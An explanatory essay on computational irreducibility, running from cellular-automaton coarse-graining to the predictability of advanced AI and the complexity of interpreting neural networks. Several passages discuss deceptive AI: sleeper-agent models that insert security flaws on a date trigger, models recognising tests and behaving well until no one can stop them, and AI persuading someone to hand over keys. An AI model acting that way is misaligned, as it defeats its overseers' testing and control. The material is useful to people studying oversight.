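The definition also concerns how running time grows, so it doesn't settle which of two programs is faster for a particular n. Two programs whose running times grow at the same rate can still differ in speed by a factor of a thousand at every size. A system could therefore satisfy the definition even though another program predicts its result in a thousandth of the time.

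### Ignoring the details

People rarely want to know the colour of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether they could predict automata by coarse-graining them, which means describing them with fewer, larger-scale variables. They replaced each block of neighbouring cells with one large cell and looked for a simple rule for updating the large cells.

*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes an exact test that the new rule must pass. Running the original automaton and then coarse-graining the result must give the same row as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule.

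Rule 146 is a good example. From a random starting row its pattern looks disordered. A cell becomes black only if the old colours were 111, 100 or 001. For three cells in a row to become black, the five cells above them must all have been black:

- If the first three of the five were 100, the next three would start with 00 and would have to be 001. The last three would then start with 01, which never gives black.
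- If the first three were 001, the next three would start with 01, which fails for the same reason.
- That leaves 111. The next three then start with 11, so they must also be 111, and so must the last three.

In the same way, five black cells need seven above them, and seven need nine. We can divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black if all three cells are black, and white otherwise. Three steps later, a block is black exactly when it and both its neighbours were black before. This is rule 128, which is easy to predict because every stretch of black blocks loses one block at each end until it disappears. From a random starting row, only about one block in two million is still black after nine steps.

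In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) found coarse-grained rules for automata in all of Wolfram's classes, including an automaton known to be universal. They succeeded with 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They concluded that complex physical systems can be predictable in practice, because people usually want only large-scale information.

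How much this helps depends on what a description leaves out. The blocks of rule 146 obey an exact law, but after nine steps nearly all of them are white. The law doesn't describe the single black cells and pairs inside those blocks, which make up almost the whole visible pattern. Tabatabaei Ghomi mentions that coarse-graining can turn rule 110 into rule 0, which makes every cell white after one step. Rule 0 is perfectly predictable, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted the result of a computation running on rule 110.

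The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of each made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld could search only small blocks, so coarse-grained rules for these exceptions may exist at larger block sizes.

### Does irreducibility make a system unpredictable?

Some philosophers have used irreducibility to explain emergence, in which a whole behaves in ways that its parts don't seem to account for. Mark Bedau proposed that a system's behaviour is emergent if one can derive it only by simulating the system. The motion of a ball in a pinball machine seems to qualify, because people have to follow the ball from one bumper to the next, whereas a formula gives a pendulum's position at any time. Bedau relied on irreducibility to show that nobody will ever find a formula for the ball's motion.

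Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility can't show this, whichever way one defines it:

- If it means that the halting problem applies, then no single method works in every case. Different methods could still predict large groups of cases.
- If it means that no method has a slower-growing running time, it guarantees nothing about short periods, during which a method that is worse in the long run may be faster.
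- If it means that an exact prediction is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), people may still find a good approximate answer quickly, as they often do when planning routes.

On his view, irreducibility rules out only predictions that cover every case, extend indefinitely into the future, or are perfectly precise and certain. No science meets these standards. Meteorologists give the chance of rain in a region rather than the path of every drop, and people still call their forecasts successful. If prediction had to be perfect, every physical system would count as unpredictable, and we could no longer use the word to distinguish pinball from a pendulum.

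The argument shows that irreducibility alone does not rule out useful prediction, but it doesn't show that a useful approximation exists for any particular system. For example, each cell in rule 30's centre column is either black or white, so a forecast of a cell's colour can't be nearly right, as a temperature forecast can.

Tabatabaei Ghomi measures success with the Brier score, which compares the probabilities in a forecast with what happens. For two possible outcomes, it runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for one who is always certain and always wrong. Someone who gave every cell of the column a 50% chance of being black would score 0.5. No known method does noticeably better with much less computation than running the rule.

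Approximation works when small errors stay small or cancel out, or when the question concerns an average. Irreducibility doesn't determine whether a given system and question meet any of these conditions.

### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram argues that even an irreducible system always contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", which are features that people can work out by a shortcut. He regards much of science as a search for these pockets. He hasn't proved that they always exist, but researchers have found some in rule 30.

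One is at the right-hand end of each row. Starting from row 0, the lengths of the last unbroken run of black cells are

1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, ...

Rowland (2006) proved in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* that this sequence has a nested structure. The length for a given row depends on how many zeros end the binary form of the row's number plus 1. Counts of 0 to 6 zeros give lengths of 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 15 respectively. For row 999,999, adding 1 gives 1,000,000, which ends in six zeros in binary, so we can tell without running the rule that the row ends with exactly 15 black cells.

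The left side has a larger region of order, where the diagonals eventually repeat. In the first 100,000 steps, the boundary between order and disorder moved left by about a quarter of a cell per step, while the edge of the pattern moved by a whole cell. The ordered region therefore covered about three-quarters of the left half of the pattern.

This order gets more complicated further in. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) proves that the diagonals' periods grow without limit towards the middle from both sides. Nersissian also gives formulas that compute a distant cell on a diagonal with a few tests on binary digits, much like the formula for rule 90. But he warns that a formula's shortness doesn't limit the work needed to find it. The centre column crosses a new diagonal at each step, so the formulas don't provide a shortcut for computing it.

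### What irreducibility would rule out

If somebody proved that rule 30's centre column is irreducible, people would know that they can't find the colour of a distant cell in it with much less computation than running the rule takes. This bears on one of the four tests of understanding, finding the output for one input, and it affects only how much computation that takes.

They could still find the output by simulation, even before the system produces it. A machine that updated its row once a second would take almost 32 years to reach step one billion, yet Wolfram has already published the first billion cells of the column. Irreducibility limits how much computation people can save, but they can still do the same computation sooner on a faster machine.

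Irreducibility also doesn't prevent people from proving things about every step at once. Jen's theorem about pairs of columns covers infinitely many steps, more than any simulation could run, and her proof would still be valid if the centre column were irreducible. Condrey's theorem also holds for every finite starting row, of which there are infinitely many. Both proofs are short, and neither predicts the colour of any particular cell in the centre column.

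## 1993 to 2026: predicting advanced AI systems

To learn about Rule 30's distant rows, people have to run it or prove something about it, because it has no aim. With an intelligent system, they can also ask what it is trying to achieve. Writers on AI have disagreed since the 1990s about how much this helps them predict a system that is more intelligent than they are.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) expected people to create advanced AI systems, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought progress would then become so fast that people would have to discard their models of the future. Science-fiction writers had faced this problem first, because they try to describe in detail what technology might do. They felt "an opaque wall across the future", which had once seemed millions of years away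 but was getting closer.

Other people thought they could predict some things about a future with advanced AI, and Yampolskiy collects several of their replies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected superintelligent machines to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several of them competed, people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some futures.

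In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used chess to make a more general point. A weak player can't foresee the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If she always could, she could play as well as he does. But she can be almost certain that he will beat an ordinary opponent. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport can know that they will end up there without knowing which turns he will take.

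Chess ratings put a number on this kind of prediction. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. At his peak rating of 2,851, Kasparov should score about 0.9996 against a club player rated 1,500, which means dropping one point in roughly 2,400 games. The calculation doesn't involve a single move.

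If a thermostat is set to 20 °C, people can likewise predict next week's room temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. Such predictions require knowing what the system steers towards and whether it can get there. The rules of chess define Kasparov's aim, and his record shows his ability. It is much harder to find out what a trained neural network steers towards, if anything.

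### Does prediction require equal intelligence?

Yampolskiy turned the first half of the chess example into a proof about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of such a system, even if they know its final goals. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
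2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 if the person has a copy of the system. A beginner with a chess program on her phone can predict every move of another copy if both search to the same fixed depth with the same settings. She could also beat a grandmaster by playing those moves, but she would still be a beginner. She and her phone together are as good as the program, but this doesn't produce a contradiction, because the definition compares the superintelligence with people alone, not with people who have a copy of it.

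Slow predictions cause a similar problem. Someone who spent 1,650 years calculating Large 4's next token by hand would predict it accurately but would hardly be as capable as the model.

The proof is convincing if the person must predict every decision by thought alone, about as quickly as the system makes it. Science-fiction writers were in this position in 1993, since they had no superintelligence to run. But engineers who have built a system can run a copy in a test before releasing it.

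Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict a superintelligence better than chance, and that they can often foresee an overall result without the intermediate steps. He still concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, but that doesn't follow from the proof. A programmer can add a few lines of code to a chess program to reject illegal moves. She may lose every game to it without foreseeing a move, but she knows that all its moves will be legal. AI safety is harder because nobody knows how to write a similar check that rejects harmful actions.

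### Systems that forecast themselves

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look for an obstacle that would also affect predictions about safety. They start with a set of acceptable outcomes, such as all outcomes in which humanity survives, or all in which the system never lies to its operators. Their "prediction problem" is to find a method that determines whether running a given system will lead to one of these outcomes. They consider this problem more basic than giving AI good goals, because people can't tell whether an AI's goals are good without knowing what it will do.

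Knowing a system's goal would make the problem much easier, as it does with Kasparov, but they doubt that people can know it independently. If "goal" is only a summary of what the system tends to do, people have to learn what it does first. If the system acquired its goal in training, people may be wrong about what that goal is. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze might start painting the ground once it is outside and has some red paint. Engineers would know a goal they had written directly into a system, but the systems most likely to become highly intelligent don't have one.

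They then argue that no method can guarantee that a highly intelligent system is safe:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a method could determine with certainty whether a sufficiently intelligent system will act safely, the system could use it to predict the results of its own deliberation.
3. Therefore no such method exists.

They defend the first premise as intuitively plausible, since deliberating means weighing reasons and the result depends on that weighing. They support the second by arguing that the method would have to be simpler than the system it checks, and that a sufficiently intelligent system can use anything simpler than itself.

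One can prove the first premise for a system that always does the opposite of what it has forecast for itself. Such a system is Contrary with a forecast in place of the halting checker. But most systems needn't behave like that, and people are often certain about some features of a decision before they make it. A chess player still thinking about her move knows that it will be legal, and a prisoner deciding how to spend the evening knows that he will spend it in his cell. A method that established only features like these could still guarantee some kinds of safety without conflicting with the premise.

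Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that the argument doesn't affect probabilistic forecasts. People often make these about themselves, as when they say they probably won't have ice cream for dinner. Because the stakes are so high, the two writers want any such forecast about a highly intelligent system to have a provable margin of error, but they know of no method that provides one. This conclusion is weaker than the impossibility they began with, but it is a more practical objection to releasing such a system.

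### Power and predictability

Wolfram's *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023) applies computational irreducibility to AI. He argues that if an AI's behaviour is irreducible, no set of rules can guarantee that it will never do anything bad. People who look inside it may see a few steps but shouldn't expect a simple explanation of what it did. They can rule out surprises only by making the system reducible, which stops it from using "the full power of computation".

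But irreducibility still allows proofs about all outcomes, even though it rules out shortcuts to a particular one. Some computers therefore combine full power with firm guarantees. The verified operating-system core seL4 can run any program that fits in memory, including rule 110. Researchers have proved that a program running on seL4 can't alter memory that it has no permission to alter. They didn't have to predict what the program would do, because the core controls which memory the program can reach. This makes the trade-off less strict than Wolfram suggests. Still, the guarantee covers only the computer, so the core can't prevent harm if somebody follows bad advice that a program prints.

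Wolfram expects people to live with AI much as they live with the weather, and to discover rough laws of its behaviour that may resemble psychology more than physics. In 2022 Peter Park made a similar comparison with ecology. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without following every orbit in between. Ecologists have no such shortcut for predicting what an invasive species will do to a lake, and some have blamed irreducibility. They point out that nobody can list in advance which features of the surroundings will matter, that many species interact, and that organisms create new habitats.

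Park argued that an AI agent and its surroundings will probably have all three of these features. If so, the most efficient way to predict the agent would be to run it in the exact environment where it will work, and studying the network's circuits would be unlikely to do better. He thought simple models could still give some reliable predictions, as Ronald Fisher's argument about sex ratios does in biology. If males were scarce, each would have more offspring on average than each female, so parents who produced more sons would have more grandchildren, and the shortage would disappear. This explains why most species have about equal numbers of males and females, without tracking individual animals. Park warned that predictions this precise are very rare and cover only one narrow feature.

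The comparison with ecosystems fits an AI agent at work in the world better than a model on a test computer. Engineers can save a model's exact state, change one word or one parameter, and rerun it as often as they like, but ecologists can't restore a lake to an earlier state and remove one fish. Ecologists also can't measure everything in a lake, so their failed predictions are weak evidence that the lake has no computational shortcut.

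### Tests that fit more than one goal

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Arvan (2025) argues that no amount of testing can show which goal a model has learned. He compares the goal of telling people the truth with the goal of telling them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lying. Everything observed before that moment fits both goals. Researchers also cannot safely test how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity.

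Simple counting supports part of this. If a model gives a yes-or-no answer to each of N possible inputs, and researchers test m of them, the tests leave

2<sup>N − m</sup>

possible patterns of answers to the rest. Arvan calls the number of possible prompts "uncountably large". For a model that accepts a limited amount of text it is finite, but still far too large for testing alone.

The argument is flawed because it applies to everything people learn from experience. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if people first examine them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Before that date, every emerald people have examined is both green and grue. People still expect the next emerald to be green, with good reason, although their observations don't prove that it will be. If hypotheses that fit the same evidence were always equally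 credible, nobody could predict anything.

Unlike an emerald, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which helps Arvan's argument. A system whose goals conflict with its developers' also has a reason to behave well until no one can stop it. A change in behaviour after testing is therefore a more serious possibility for a model than for an emerald, and people need evidence about how likely it is.

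In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and tests that used only 2023 prompts would have missed it. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple measurement of activity inside the networks could predict, almost without error, which prompts would lead to a flaw. Arvan says that research on a model's inner workings has the same weakness as testing because it also covers only a few situations. In this case, though, the measurement predicted flaws that the models' earlier good behaviour gave no sign of. Nobody knows whether it would work as well on a hidden goal that researchers hadn't planted.

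### Where irreducibility could enter a language model

An argument from irreducibility applies only to a system that carries out long computations with no shortcut. Wolfram himself considers the computation in a single pass through a neural network too "shallow" to be irreducible, but he suspects that a model that repeatedly takes its own text as input could, in some formal sense, carry out any computation.

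Researchers have since made both parts of this more precise. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks whose layers combine information from different positions in the text. A longer text requires more computation in each layer, much of which can be done in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute whatever a transformer computes in one pass, provided that the number of bits the transformer uses to store each number grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Each part of such a circuit counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the total with a threshold, and the number of parts grows polynomially with the length of the text. The problems these circuits can solve are among the easiest to divide among many processors.

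In one puzzle, five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and a text lists swaps, such as 2 with 5, then 1 with 3. The task is to work out where the ball ends up. Most specialists believe that no fixed number of circuit layers is enough to do this for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some lists will be too long for any given transformer to handle in one pass.

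But those lists may be very long. Many processors can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, as when adding a long list of numbers, and finish a thousand swaps in ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a transformer can solve problems of this kind if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. A real model with a hundred layers might therefore be deep enough for any list it can accept, although training might not produce the right parameters.

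The game is easier for a model that writes down its reasoning. It can record the ball's position after each swap, and to write the next position it needs only the last one and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if they may write a number of reasoning tokens that grows polynomially with the length of the question. In their construction, a transformer imitates a Turing machine and writes one token per step:

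1. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it has just written and the direction it has moved.
2. The network works out the head's current position from all the moves so far.
3. It finds the most recent symbol written at that position.
4. The state and the symbol determine the next token.

A suitable transformer could therefore run Timed Contrary with a limit of, say, n<sup>3</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>n</sup>. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that no method can answer every such question in far fewer steps. So a language model that writes out its reasoning can be irreducible, at least for questions designed to have no shortcut. Extra length alone isn't enough, because Merrill and Sabharwal showed in other work from 2025 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can still solve only the problems that the threshold circuits can solve when the added tokens are blank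 filler.

These theorems establish what some transformer could do, but a trained model may do something much simpler. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's answers with and without its written reasoning. On three of their eight sets of questions, the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers, so for most of those questions, skipping the reasoning was a shortcut to the model's answer. On a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers. The proportions may be quite different for newer models, which companies train to reason at length.

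### The cost of running it again

Even reasoning with no shortcut is cheap to repeat. For each token, a model does about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. If N is the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens, the total is about 2NT. For a million tokens from Large 4, this is

2 × 52,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10<sup>17</sup> operations.

A computer that did 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would finish in under two minutes. This leaves out comparing each token with earlier ones, which could multiply the total by about ten when the text is this long. The model also has to produce its tokens one after another, and at a hundred tokens a second, a million would take nearly three hours. Someone who has a recording of the run can check it faster, because a transformer can process all the tokens of a known text in parallel.

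Predicting the exact text also requires the same random choices and the same rounding. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They got 80 different replies, although their software always picked the most probable token. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

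The replies differed because the order in which a processor adds numbers affects the rounding, and this order varied with the number of requests the server was handling. A tiny rounding difference could change which token scored highest, and the rest of the reply depended on that token. When the researchers kept the order of the calculations consistent, they got 1,000 identical replies.

Engineers can test many inputs. A thousand of the computers in the example could run a billion conversations of a thousand tokens each in about 29 hours. But even the small model from the discussion of Rice's theorem has 10<sup>5000</sup> possible inputs, so a billion tests would cover almost none of them.

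### Agents in a chaotic world

To rerun an agent's work, engineers must give the model the same web pages, emails and error messages it received the first time, which they can record as the agent works. To predict what the agent will do next month, they would need next month's emails, so they would have to predict what people will write.

Chaos makes some of this impossible however much computing power people have. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by a roughly constant factor in each period. Suppose that each bounce of a pinball multiplies the error in its predicted position by ten. An initial error e then becomes

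e × 10<sup>n</sup>

after n bounces. If someone measures the ball's starting position to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the prediction can be wrong by a centimetre after four bounces. A measurement a thousand times as precise buys only three more bounces. Rule 30 would be hard to predict for a different reason, because everyone knows its starting row exactly and only the computation is in the way.

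The research group AI Impacts collects the consequences of chaos for AI in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). It puts the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about ten days. Networks of neurons can also be chaotic, with errors growing noticeably in less than a second. Nobody knows how much human behaviour depends on this chaos, and much of that behaviour is predictable anyway. But if a user's exact words depend on chaotic activity in the brain, even a perfect copy of a model wouldn't let engineers predict a long conversation with that user.

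Feedback spreads the differences further. An agent that finds one different search result may word an email differently, get a different reply, and end up working on a different problem. Engineers would have to predict the agent and its surroundings together, because each keeps changing the other.

Chaos would limit a superhuman AI as well. In one scenario that AI Impacts considers ridiculous, an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a long chain of events that ends in human extinction. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because something chaotic would interrupt it. Computers have played chess better than any person since 1997, but they can't plan a pinball's path more than a few bounces ahead. They could still beat people at pinball by reacting faster and avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table.

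An AI with a long-term aim would likewise have to keep correcting its course, as a thermostat does when the weather changes. Its individual actions would depend on accidents nobody can foresee, but the corrections would cancel many of the accidents' effects. Chaos therefore interferes less with predicting where a capable system will end up than with predicting how it will get there, though people still have to know the system's aim to make use of this.

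### Predictions that remain possible

People may be able to guess some of a system's goals without knowing its final goal. Yampolskiy claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. Money and computing power, for example, are useful for achieving almost anything, so many kinds of agent have a reason to seek them. But a particular trained model may not act on that reason. It might also prioritize following instructions over any result in the world.

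Estimating how often a model succeeds or fails requires less knowledge of its aims. If a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p = 3/n, this is about 5%. Engineers who see no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. For the billion conversations in the earlier example, this limit would be about three in a billion.

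This calculation doesn't require looking inside the model, and it works no matter how irreducible the model's reasoning is. But it assumes that engineers choose the test conversations at random from the kind the model will handle later. Engineers would learn little from it about a model that behaves differently after a certain date, or about a user who keeps trying unusual prompts until one causes a failure. They also can't use it to estimate a rate for situations that nobody can test.

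Hard limits apply in those situations too. An AI can't send a signal faster than light or turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry, whatever its goals are. It also can't try every 128-bit encryption key, because at 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second that would take about ten trillion years. But each such limit rules out only one way of achieving a goal. An AI that couldn't try every key might still find a mistake in the encryption software, or persuade somebody to give it the key.

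## 2020 to 2026: theorems on explaining neural networks

People could predict a system's behavior correctly every time and still not know why it behaves that way. Since 2020, computer scientists have proved theorems about how much work it takes to find an explanation of a neural network and how long a completely accurate explanation has to be.

### Explaining one decision

Suppose that a journal uses an AI model to accept or reject papers, and an author wants to know why it rejected hers. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use this example to introduce three questions that an explanation might answer:

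- What is the smallest change that would have led to acceptance?
- What is the smallest set of facts about the paper that guaranteed its rejection, whatever the rest was like?
- Given certain facts about a paper, how many of the possible papers that fit them would the model accept?

They assume that every fact is a yes or a no and compare three kinds of model. A linear model gives points for each fact and accepts the paper if the total is high enough. A decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. The third kind is a neural network with several layers.

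The smallest change is easy to find in a linear model by trying the most valuable missing item first. Suppose a paper needs 4 points to be accepted, and gets 3 for a new result, 2 for clear writing and 1 for being short. A paper that is only short has 1 point, and adding a new result brings it to 4. This method can fail in a neural network, where the effect of one change can depend on all the others.

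| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest set that guarantees the decision | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ<sub>2</sub>-complete |
| Number of accepted cases | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting all the solutions to a SAT problem. A Σ<sub>2</sub> problem is to decide whether something exists that works in every case, such as a set of facts that leads to rejection whatever the rest of the paper contains. Checking a proposed set for a neural network may still mean searching through every paper that fits it. Specialists believe both classes contain problems harder than any in NP.

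The results in the table match the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than linear models or decision diagrams. Which of those two is harder to explain depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that interpretability is best defined by how much computation an explanation takes. A computer could quickly find the smallest set of facts behind a linear model's decision, but that set might still contain 100,000 facts.

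### A logic puzzle inside a network

We can see why the smallest change is hard to find by building a network that contains a SAT problem. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "a or not b or c". A unit with weights −1, 1 and −1 computes b − a − c and replaces a negative total with zero. It passes on 1 if b is true and a and c are false, which is the only way to break the condition, and otherwise it passes on 0. Similar units, some with an added constant, work for other conditions. The rest of the construction takes four steps:

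1. Build one such unit for each condition in the list.
2. Add a final unit that answers "yes" if all these units pass on 0, and "no" otherwise.
3. Run the network with every letter false. If it answers "yes", this choice meets every condition.
4. If it answers "no", look for the smallest change to the input that makes it answer "yes". Such a change exists exactly when some choice of letters meets every condition.

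A fast method for finding the smallest change in any network would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly. The network needs only one layer between its inputs and its final unit, so a SAT problem with 400 conditions fits into 401 units. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a version with two such layers for inputs that can be any number. In that version, a fractional input never scores higher than the 0s and 1s it rounds to.

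### Finding the parts that matter

These explanations concern a model's inputs, whereas researchers who look inside networks hope that each behaviour comes from a small circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed how hard it is to find such a circuit in multilayer perceptrons, plain layered networks that transformers also contain as components.

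Here, a circuit is a set of units in the network. It is sufficient if it produces the same output as the whole network when all the other units are switched off. The whole network is always sufficient, so the useful question is whether a circuit of limited size, such as at most 50 units, is also sufficient. The local version of this question concerns one given input, and the global version concerns every possible input.

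The local question is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed set of 50 units by running the network and the circuit once each. The global question is whether some set of 50 units works for every input, which makes it Σ<sub>2</sub>-complete. SAT solvers can help with the local question because it translates efficiently into SAT. If the usual assumptions are right, no efficient translation exists for the global question.

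A circuit that agrees with the network on a thousand examples may still disagree with it on other inputs, and finding out whether it does is a separate hard problem. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified account of a network passes its tests but fails on different data.

They also considered three other things that researchers look for. One is the smallest set of units whose removal changes the output. Another is a small set that shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit, so that removing the set would break them all. The third is a small set that makes the network give a chosen output when researchers replace the set's activity with activity recorded on another input. All three problems are NP-hard, both for given inputs and for all inputs. Counting the sufficient circuits is #P-hard.

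### Why shallow networks don't help

Some hard problems become manageable if one feature stays small. Suppose a method for finding a circuit of k units in a network of n units takes n × 2<sup>k</sup> steps. Finding a circuit of 10 units in a network of 10,000 would then take about ten million steps. Trying every set of 10 units would mean checking about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> sets, which would take some 87 million years at 10<sup>18</sup> sets a second.

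Adolfi and colleagues examined whether a method like the first one is possible when the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, the size of its weights, and the size of the circuit are all small. Even then, finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard, which specialists take to mean that no such method exists. A shallow network can still have very wide layers, and the number of possible sets of units depends only on how many units there are.

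The belief about W[1]-hard problems follows from the exponential time hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a refutation of that hypothesis. If the refutation is correct, specialists have lost one reason for the belief, though it doesn't show that these problems are easy.

Barceló and colleagues proved that some questions about inputs are harder to answer for deeper networks, which suggests that shallow ones are easier to interpret. But Adolfi and colleagues later proved that finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer between input and output.

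Finding a circuit that is only nearly the smallest is still hard. Under the usual assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. This also holds for methods that make random choices and for methods that may be wrong about a small number of networks.

### Circuits that are easier to find

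Adolfi and colleagues found a weaker goal that is tractable for a given input. They call a sufficient circuit quasi-minimal if it contains at least one unit known to be essential, meaning the circuit fails without it. The other units may be useless.

Binary search finds such a circuit. A network of a million units works with all of them and, we can assume, fails with none. The search puts the units in a fixed order and tests the network with only the first half. If the network still works, the next test keeps only the first quarter, and otherwise the first three quarters. After about 20 tests, this finds a number k such that the network works with the first k units but not with the first k − 1. Unit k is therefore essential to that circuit, but the circuit may still contain hundreds of thousands of units.

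It is also easy to find units that respond strongly to every picture in one group and weakly to every picture in another, because running the network on both groups is enough. But a unit that responds to pictures of cats may have no effect on the network's answer, so an engineer would still need to test the network without it.

A computer can also check whether an output stays the same when units are removed, if only a few units are in question. With 20 units there are about a million combinations, and a computer can try them all for a single input.

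### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four degrees of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six units. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1:

- Unit 1 copies y.
- Units 2 and 3 both copy x.
- Units 4 and 5 are both 1 if x and y differ, and 0 otherwise.
- Unit 6 is always 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of units are 1, which makes it equal to y in every case. Four circuits have this output, with different degrees of minimality:

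| Circuit | Degree | What one can still remove |
|---|---|---|
| All six units | quasi-minimal | unit 6, but not unit 1 |
| Units 1, 2 and 3 | locally minimal | no single unit, but units 2 and 3 together |
| Units 2 and 4 | subset-minimal | nothing |
| Unit 1 | smallest possible | nothing |

The last two circuits are both faithful on every input, and removing parts from either would make it unfaithful. Yet they suggest different explanations, because one uses unit 1, which copies y, and the other uses units 2 and 4, which recover y from x and a comparison. A network can therefore have several correct explanations of the same behaviour.

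Hadad and colleagues then searched for circuits in small image-recognition networks. They connected the circuit and the full network to the same input and used a verification program to prove that the two outputs stay close for every small change to the image. The usual approach is to test a circuit on sample images.

For handwritten digits, the sampling method took 0.3 seconds per circuit, but only 19% of its circuits stayed faithful under all the small changes. The circuits with proofs all stayed faithful, but took about ten minutes each. They were slightly larger, averaging 16 units rather than 13. For small colour photographs, 46.5% of the sampled circuits stayed faithful, and the proofs took about 50 minutes. A proof gives a stronger guarantee than testing any number of samples, but it covers only the chosen images and small changes to them.

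The researchers also calculated a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit. They looked for blocking sets, which are groups of units whose altered activity breaks any circuit that contains none of them. A faithful circuit must include at least one unit from every blocking set, so if there are five blocking sets and no two share a unit, the circuit needs at least five units. In some runs, the circuit they had found was exactly the size of this lower limit.

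Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies the related problem of proving that a system doesn't need one of its inputs. People can see by inspection when a program never reads an input, but if it does read the input, they must show that changing the input never changes the answer. For systems described by a compact logic circuit, Simas proves that this task is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as proving that a SAT problem has no solution.

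Simas gives the example of a program that recognises digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to determine all the program's answers. Determining its answers for all 4<sup>16</sup> (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs takes 15. Two images that differ only in the top-left block can get different answers, but an explanation that ignored this block would still have matched the program on every test image.

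Simas didn't have to try all the combinations, because the program was a decision tree. Each end point of the tree covers a box of inputs that all get the same answer, so comparing the boxes was enough. A hard check can become easy if someone already knows the system's structure.

### Are trained networks easier?

The hardness proofs rely on networks built for the purpose, such as the one that encodes a logic puzzle. Trained networks might be easier to analyse, just as SAT problems from chip design are easier to solve than the worst case.

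Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Different methods for finding circuits often give different results, and many of the circuits aren't faithful. One well-known method removes parts of a network one at a time when removing them has little effect. Because it takes polynomial time, they don't expect it to find minimal circuits in general. But it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones, which would explain why it sometimes works. These methods' failures are weak evidence that trained networks are hard to analyse, though, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

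Hadad and colleagues found provably smallest circuits in a few small image networks, even though finding such circuits is hard in general. This is some evidence that neural networks can be made understandable, but the circuits had at most a few dozen parts, and current verification programs are still too limited for state-of-the-art models.

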